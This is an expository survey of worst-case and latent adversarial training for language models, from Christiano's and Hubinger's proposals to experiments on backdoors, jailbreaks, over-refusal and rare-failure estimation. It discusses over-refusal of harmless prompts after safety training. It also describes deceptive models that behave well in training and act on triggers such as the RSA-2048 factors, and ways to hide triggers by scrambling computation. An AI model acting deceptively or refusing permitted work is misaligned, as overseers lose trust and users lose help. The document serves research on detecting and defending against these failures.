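All three probabilities concern an input that M receives in deployment, and P(α) is the probability that this input fits the description α. In training, the adversary picks α and Amp(M) estimates both factors. It is no longer necessary to ban the description about killing everyone, because for a good model, inputs that fit it would be so improbable that the product is close to 0.

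Each product equals P(α and unacceptable) by the definition of conditional probability, so it cannot exceed P(unacceptable). The maximum is therefore a lower bound on the true risk if the probabilities are exact, whereas a convex certificate gives an upper bound.

Suppose 1% of the inputs in deployment contain trigger A and the model fails on half of them, while another 2% contain trigger B and the model fails on a tenth of those. Multiplying gives risks of 0.5% and 0.2%, which add up to a true risk of 0.7%. If the adversary may name only one trigger, the formula gives 0.5%. It can underestimate the risk by much more when there are many triggers. With a thousand separate triggers that each contribute 0.01%, the true risk is 10% and the formula gives 0.01%.

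The broader description "A or B" closes the gap, since its product is 3% × 23.3%, or 0.7%. Hubinger wrote that the formula is exact only if some α picks out precisely the failures, but a commenter on the post pointed out that this condition is too strict. The α with the largest product only needs to cover all the failures. Even the trivial description "any input at all" is enough, since its product is 1 × P(unacceptable).

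So the bound is exact when the adversary contributes nothing and the whole task is left to the probability estimator. Hubinger accepts that much of the difficulty has moved from the adversary to the estimator, but he still sees reasons to keep an adversary. A specific description gives the estimator useful information, and the penalty provides a reward signal for training the adversary.

The estimates are hard to make because nobody can generate inputs that contain the factors of RSA-2048 and count how often the model fails. It is also unclear what such a probability means, since a number's factors are a matter of logic, not chance. Hubinger suggests instead asking Amp(M) for the fair price of a contract that pays a dollar if α holds and the model behaves unacceptably, and gives a full refund if α does not hold. He also hopes that the estimator can ignore most descriptions, because a condition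 that M cannot test for shouldn't affect its behaviour, and Amp(M) should have information about every condition that M has information about.

Another complication is that training affects what happens in deployment. A commenter worried that if the adversary names a trigger, training will predictably remove the failure. That would make the trigger a poor choice, so the adversary wouldn't name it and the failure would remain. One way to avoid this is to ask what would happen if training stopped now and the model were deployed immediately.

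The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded, now works directly on estimating how often a model will cause a catastrophe, based on the model's internal mechanisms. It plans to build an estimator that withstands adversaries and then train the model until the estimate is acceptably small.

### How far ordinary testing goes

Testing also yields an estimate of the risk. Suppose a model behaves acceptably in n training steps and will then run for m steps in deployment, with the same unknown chance of failure at every step. If every value of that chance is equally likely beforehand, the probability of at least one failure in deployment is

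m / (m + n + 1)

After a million acceptable steps, the risk of a failure is about 1% over the next 10,000 steps and about 50% over the next million. If real damage takes two failures, the risk of it over the next 10,000 steps is roughly 0.01%.

Hubinger finds nearly the same risk for a model that deliberately misbehaves at random. Such a model would choose its rate of misbehaviour to maximise its chance of getting through training and then misbehaving at least once in deployment. If p is the probability that it behaves well at each step, it maximises pⁿ(1 − pᵐ), and at the best p it misbehaves in deployment with probability m/(m + n).

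These formulas hold only if the model can't tell deployment from training. A deceptive model, one that behaves well in training so that it can do something else later, would look for differences between the two. One such difference is the presence of the factors of RSA-2048, which can't appear in training inputs because nobody can compute them yet. Today's date may be another.

### Recursion, oversight and transparency

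In Hubinger's scheme, the adversary, the judge and the estimator are all built from M, so if M is deceptive, Amp(M) may be deceptive too. He calls this the recursion problem. He proposes first keeping humans in the loop, at least early on. An older, trusted version of M can also do the overseeing, provided it checks new versions often enough that none has time to become capable of deceiving it. If it finds a problem, it can search the saved versions for the point where the problem began, and training restarts from just before that point. The scheme only has to work on the models that training passes through.

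The oversight problem is how a trustworthy Amp(M) can correct an unacceptable M. Hubinger breaks it down into four conditions, where ε is the highest risk anyone is willing to accept:

- If the estimator puts the risk below ε, the true risk is below ε.
- If a model's risk is above ε, some description would convince the estimator of this.
- The adversary can find such a description without too much difficulty.
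- Training can find a good model whose risk the estimator confidently puts below ε.

The requirement that the true risk be below ε whenever the estimate is would serve the same purpose as soundness, but it relies on the estimator's judgement rather than a proof. Hubinger would use a pessimistic estimator that stays highly uncertain by default and lowers its estimate only when it understands the model well enough that it would have noticed any unacceptable behaviour. Such an estimator counts failures that may not exist, so it can overestimate the true risk, much as a convex relaxation's bound does.

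Pessimism makes bad models easier to reject, because the adversary only has to describe a moderately plausible failure that the estimator can't rule out, rather than demonstrate one. But the estimator will also reject a good model that isn't transparent enough. Hubinger therefore regards the last condition, that training can find a capable model transparent enough to pass, as the most critical. Certified training has the same difficulty on a small scale, because certificates are mostly vacuous for networks that weren't trained to be certifiable.

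He concludes that the proposal should mostly work if a model can be made transparent enough without becoming much weaker or harder to find, and that it has little chance otherwise. Amp(M) would need more information about M than M itself has, including the facts M relies on, the conditions on which its good behaviour depends, what it would do in situations nobody can construct, and what its internal search, if any, is optimising for. Developers could inspect the finished model, reward transparency during training, or choose an architecture that is easier to understand.

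Hubinger sketches a design that splits a model into a world model, a search procedure and an objective, so that the overseer can check the objective directly. One reader doubted that intelligent systems must be divided this way. Another design keeps only the world model. A commenter objected that accurate prediction may require search. For example, to predict Apple's share price on the day of a product launch, a model might have to work out whether the company's engineers could solve a technical problem.

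### Objections and replies

A commenter on Christiano's essay objected that verification methods usually assume fast, unlimited access to the specification, whereas here every query means consulting an expensive overseer. The commenter expected a worst-case guarantee to need orders of magnitude more queries than training does, and the ratio to get worse in more complex environments. Christiano replied that this need not be so if the property is easy and the task is hard. If even a random model has the property, or every model has a close neighbour that does, while the task takes nearly all of the model's capacity, verification might not add much to what training already requires. The commenter agreed that the number of queries was not a clear obstruction. The commenter had also argued that even if an adversary finds every failure, the developers have no strong argument that it has done so.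 Christiano's reply about queries does not address this.

Training a model to pass the acceptability check may also simply make it better at hiding its failures. A commenter raised this with Hubinger as a case of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop working once it becomes a target. Hubinger called it one of the main concerns, but replied that the check only has to work before the model becomes deceptive. Until then nothing is trying to fool the check, and the danger is ordinary overfitting, which he thought solvable. He hoped to use the check to enforce some easily verified property that rules out deception, such as myopia. A myopic model is, roughly, one that optimizes only for its current task, so it has nothing to gain from behaving well now in order to pursue other goals later.

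This reply depends on a property that excludes deception and that the overseer can confirm from early in training onwards. According to a later comment, Hubinger came to prefer inspecting a model for such a property without using pseudo-inputs. Christiano had been more cautious about training against transparency tools, because repeated selection might remove only the failures that people can understand. He wrote that unless developers had a great deal of faith in their tools, they should treat a single potential catastrophe found this way as a near miss and seriously rework the project.

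Another commenter pointed out that the adversary has to find the dangerous condition, while the model only has to recognise it when it arises, which is usually easier. As a partial answer, the commenter argued that a model which plans to misbehave under some condition must already represent that condition internally, so the adversary has much less searching to do if the model is sufficiently transparent. This doesn't help with what Hubinger calls suboptimality alignment, where a model behaves well only because of some gap in its knowledge or reasoning. Such a model might become deceptive if it had more information or more time to think, but it doesn't yet represent the circumstances in which that would happen.

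Even a trigger already in the weights may be hard to find. A model could test for the factors of RSA-2048 with deliberately scrambled computation, and deciding whether two circuits compute the same function in general takes a lot of computation.

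## Attempts to carry the proposal out on neural networks

*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) tested adversarial training without relaxation, in an experiment that Christiano had suggested. The researchers trained a classifier to reject story continuations in which someone gets hurt, then retrained it on failures that paid contractors found, partly with a tool that suggested which words to swap. Retraining raised the time a contractor needed to find another failure from 13 to 26 minutes with the tool and from 20 to 44 without it, but contractors still found failures. Random testing could not show the improvement, because every version of the classifier missed two or three of the 2,447 injuries in a set of ordinary story snippets.

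### Changing the activations instead of the input

Jermyn (2022), in *Latent Adversarial Training*, proposed that the adversary change the model's internal activations instead of its input. In Christiano's example, the model misbehaves only when its input contains the factors of RSA-2048. The model presumably has an internal switch that records whether the factors have appeared. The adversary, which Jermyn calls the Surgeon, can flip this switch while the model processes an ordinary input, without factoring anything. Training then teaches the model to behave well even with the switch flipped. The altered activations act as a pseudo-input because they stand for whatever input would put the model in that state.

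A Surgeon without limits can always make the model fail. For example, if a language model must never write a certain word, the Surgeon can alter the final layer's activations until the word comes out, whatever the model has learned. Jermyn therefore suggested keeping the Surgeon away from the last few layers, letting it alter perhaps 10% of the activations in any other layer, and capping the size of each change. These limits serve the same purpose as Christiano's condition that a good model must be able to pass. Jermyn also wanted the Surgeon to be a simple search program that people fully understand, since a misaligned Surgeon could train the model to be deceptive.

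Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, tested the idea on failures that the trainer doesn't know about. Let f be the layers of the network up to some hidden layer and g the layers after it. The goal is

min over θ of Σ [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(g(f(x) + δ), y) ]

where the sum runs over the training examples. The only difference from ordinary adversarial training is that δ now changes the hidden layer and not the input. The adversary still looks for the worst δ by projected gradient descent.

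Casper and colleagues began each experiment by planting trojans, behaviours that appear only when the input contains a trigger. They then fine-tuned the model on data without the triggers and checked whether the trojans still worked and whether the model resisted kinds of attack not used in training. Making a model more robust usually lowers its ordinary accuracy somewhat, so they compared methods by the area under the curve of best trade-offs between the two.

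On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, latent training improved this area by 68% more than ordinary adversarial training did for 18 unseen attacks. The advantage was also 68% for trojans triggered by a patch pasted onto the image, but only 1.5% for trojans triggered by natural features in some photographs. On the injury-detection task from Ziegler and colleagues, the advantage was about 1% for both trojans and human-written attacks. For text, the comparison method perturbed word vectors instead of words, so both adversaries could use states that no text produces.

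The results for the language model Llama-2-7B were inconsistent. Casper and colleagues planted the same eight trojans in two experiments with different training data. Latent training removed the trojans better than ordinary adversarial training in one experiment and worse in the other. Under some settings both methods entrenched the trojans, as did random changes to the activations. The figures also show latent training at its best, because Casper and colleagues tried several layers and picked one that gave high accuracy and robustness.

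### Whether this is a relaxation

Casper and colleagues call latent attacks a relaxation of input attacks because some internal states can't come from any real input. This means the adversary has extra states to work with. But a relaxation in the mathematical sense must also include every real case, and the method doesn't ensure that.

If the layers in f stretch distances by at most a factor K, a small input change of size r moves the hidden state by at most Kr. A ball of radius ε = Kr around the ordinary state therefore contains every state that such a change can produce. Using this as a guarantee would require a proven value of K. Casper and colleagues instead tried a range of values for ε. They concede that ε is hard to interpret and that they know no principled way to choose it.

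A trigger can move the hidden state much further than ε, the radius of the ball the adversary searches during training. Suppose one activation is 0 on every ordinary input and 10 when the factors of RSA-2048 appear, and the model misbehaves whenever it exceeds 5. With ε = 3, even a complete search of the ball finds no misbehavior, so training does not push the model to remove it. With ε = 6, the adversary can cause the misbehavior, but it can also make changes of size 6 anywhere else in the layer, and a useful model may not withstand all of those.

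A commenter on Jermyn's post raised this problem. The Surgeon could try to flip the switch through many small changes to earlier activations, but finding the right ones might be as hard as factoring the number. The commenter suggested limiting the total size of the changes, so that the Surgeon could make a few large ones or many small ones. The later experiments use such limits, but the trigger's state may still lie outside them. Casper and colleagues also clip the altered activations to the range in the current batch, to keep the adversary away from irrelevant states. If a trigger drives an activation above that range, clipping excludes that value.

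The search inside the ball is also incomplete. A failure that the adversary finds may be one that no real input produces, and if it finds none, the model may still fail on real inputs. Kolter and Wong's convex outer set avoids the second problem because it provably contains every state that an allowed pixel change can produce and their dual bound doesn't depend on a search.

Nobody can yet run a sound verifier on a finished large language model, so the evidence for latent adversarial training has to come from tests.

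### Targeted attacks on language models

The adversary in these experiments was optimized only to make good answers less likely. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, used an adversary that changes the activations at several layers to make a particular harmful answer likely. The model learns to give a harmless answer regardless.

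They first tested this against jailbreaks, prompts designed to get a model to answer requests it was trained to refuse. One attack, which writes the first words of the model's answer for it, worked 48.8% of the time against Llama-3-8B. Ordinary refusal training reduced that to 13.5%, and adding adversarial changes to both the word vectors and the hidden layers reduced it to 6.8%. For an attack that searches for a string to append to the request, the figures were 19.7%, 3.9% and 0.9%. The full method lowered the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 63.8% to 61.3%.

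On Llama-2-7B, it also needed over 700 times fewer passes through the network than R2D2, which trains against actual adversarial strings, and it did as well or better on all but one measure. Gradients can guide a search over activations directly, whereas a search over text has to move between discrete tokens. Sheshadri and colleagues could still jailbreak their own model by hand, for instance by presenting a request as a question about history.

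Their second experiment is closer to what Christiano had in mind. Other researchers had given each of five language models a backdoor, a secret keyword that made the model comply with harmful requests. Sheshadri and colleagues fine-tuned these models without using the keywords, then added the keywords and had a separate model score the answers for safety. One model's score rose from −12.9 to only −8.7 after training on pairs of better and worse answers, but to 2.7 after the same training with latent attacks. Latent attacks helped against all five backdoors, while training without them made one backdoor slightly worse.

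Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that this solves the problem of "sleeper agents", models with hidden behaviours that survive safety training. Their experiment doesn't fully support that claim, because they knew roughly what the harmful behaviour looked like and trained on examples of it, and nobody had tried to hide the switch from them. Jermyn thought the method would stop working once a model had become robustly deceptive, because such a model might scramble its own internal computation. A commenter added that the training might encourage a model to do this, since scrambled activations are harder to attack.

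Another of their tests suggests that much of the unwanted ability remains in the weights. They trained models to forget hazardous knowledge of biology and cybersecurity, then retrained them up to 20 times on the same two examples. Retraining restored an average of 74.7% of the lost performance in models trained to forget without latent attacks, and 59.9% in models trained to forget with them. All the models in these experiments had fewer than ten billion parameters.

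### What the robustness costs

By 2026 other groups were using latent adversarial training as a standard baseline defence. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues, 2026) applied it to four models and tested them on twelve jailbreaks. The table gives scores out of 100 before and after training.

| Model | Safety under jailbreaks | Following instructions | Knowledge (MMLU) |
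|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 53.9 → 91.3 | 65.7 → 44.6 | 56.8 → 56.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 56.2 → 99.3 | 81.1 → 25.7 | 72.3 → 70.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.5 → 99.8 | 84.5 → 17.4 | 68.2 → 58.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 53.3 → 79.5 | 80.2 → 76.5 | 74.3 → 72.7 |

Llama-3.1-8B resisted almost all of these jailbreaks but lost most of its ability to follow instructions. Its score on MMLU, a knowledge test, fell much less, so a developer who checked only that test would have missed most of the damage. Assogba and colleagues report a single limit, ε = 6, for all four models. Tuning the limit for each model might have given a better balance, since both earlier papers found the method sensitive to such choices.

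Some of the apparent safety from latent adversarial training comes from the model refusing more prompts, including harmless ones. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (Merzouk, Smyth and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-8B on harmless prompts that look toxic. The original model refused 53% of them, and after standard latent adversarial training it refused 99%. The paper's variant uses only 66 statements about personality, such as "I insult people", and trains the model to disagree with them while the adversary pushes it to agree. With this training, the success rate of jailbreaks fell close to zero and the model refused 66% of the harmless prompts.

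In a control experiment, Merzouk and colleagues reversed the labels, training the model to agree with the bad statements and disagree with the good ones. The attack success rate still eventually became low, but the model's general ability collapsed. Training on irrelevant statements or with randomly shuffled labels had the same effect. Because general damage to the model can also lower the attack success rate, a low rate is little evidence of robustness without a broad test of what the model can still do.

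A classifier that must choose a label can't become robust by refusing, so its accuracy shows more directly how much performance is lost to robustness. He, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, trained language models to judge whether film reviews were positive. Appending an optimised string to a review made the undefended Llama-3.1-8B classifier mislabel it 97% of the time. Latent adversarial training cut this to 2% but lowered accuracy on unaltered reviews from 98% to 95%. R2D2 did not reduce accuracy, but the attack still succeeded 58% of the time, and each training step took about 22 times as much computation. Latent adversarial training was less effective on smaller models. The attack still succeeded 10% of the time against a model with three billion parameters and 14% against one with 1.4 billion.

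### Estimating rare failures without finding them

Hubinger's probability formula requires an estimate of how often a model fails under conditions that nobody can reproduce. Wu and Hilton of ARC studied a simple, measurable version of this problem in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024). They estimated how often small language models with one, two or four layers would rank a particular token first as the next token, given random inputs of a certain kind. To get reference values, they ran 2³² inputs, about 4.3 billion, for each kind. The estimators were limited to far less computation.

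*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) used the same models and data to compare estimators on tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Even 4.3 billion inputs produce each of the rarest tokens only about four times, so their reference values are rough.

One approach, importance sampling, still relies on finding inputs that produce the token. It draws inputs from an altered distribution in which such inputs are more common, then weights each one to correct for the change. If an input is 10,000 times as likely under the altered distribution, each occurrence counts as 1/10,000.

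The other approach, quadratic logit decomposition, doesn't need a triggering input. It records the activations just before the model's output for ordinary inputs and splits each into a part along a direction that favours the token and a remainder. It then combines every first part with every remainder, so a thousand inputs yield a million artificial activations, and counts how many would produce the token. Like a latent attack, it uses activations that may not come from any real input.

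Wu and Hilton compared these methods with a baseline that guesses the same probability for every token. In one model, the baseline's average loss over eight kinds of input was 6.5, compared with 3.8 for recombining activations and 2.2 and 3.3 for two versions of importance sampling. In another model, the baseline's loss was 6.9, compared with 4.9 for recombination and 3.2 for both versions of importance sampling.

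These losses make importance sampling look more reliable than it is. When it finds no triggering input, its estimate is zero and the loss is undefined. Wu and Hilton avoided this by adjusting each method's estimates with a formula fitted to known true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu object that nobody would have these probabilities in practice. Without the adjustment, importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens. Recombination avoided zeros but tended to overestimate, most strongly for the rarest tokens.

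Parulekar and Liu's estimator breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. It starts with a population of artificial activations and keeps those that come closest to producing the token. It then copies these, varies the copies at random without letting them fall below the current threshold, and repeats with a higher threshold. If half are kept each round, thirty rounds reach a probability of about one in a billion. To keep the copies realistic, the method fits a probability distribution to ordinary activations and samples from it.

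Its estimates are less biased but vary more from token to token. When overestimates and underestimates are penalized about equally, it beats recombination on the one-layer and four-layer models and ties on the two-layer model. When underestimates are penalized much more heavily, recombination does better because it tends to overestimate.

For a safety check, overestimating the failure rate is better than underestimating it, but recombination can underestimate it because it treats the two parts of an activation as independent. Suppose a failure needs one feature from each part, and each feature occurs in 0.1% of inputs. If the two always occur together, the true failure rate is 0.1%, but recombination would give an estimate of 0.0001%. Parulekar and Liu's estimator can also give underestimates, and they traced some of the worst to the extremes of the fitted distribution, where ordinary activations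 give little information. A trigger that never appears in the sample, such as the factors of RSA-2048, would not affect the fit.

Estimating the rate of a harmful behaviour is harder than estimating the rate of a single token, since the behaviour can take many forms. Parulekar and Liu describe two attempts. Angell and colleagues (2026) estimate how often a model gives a harmful answer when asked the same question repeatedly. They steer its activations to make such answers common, then correct for the steering. Jones and colleagues (2025) start from a small set of test questions and use the statistics of extreme values to forecast how the risk grows at the scale of deployment.

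Wu and colleagues (2026) come closer to ARC's aim of estimating risk from a model's internal mechanisms. According to Parulekar and Liu, the method calculates summary statistics of the activations from one layer to the next, without running any sample inputs. It can outperform sampling even for rare events. So far it applies only to wide, simple networks with random weights and inputs from a known Gaussian distribution, whereas a language model has trained weights and inputs whose distribution has no known formula.
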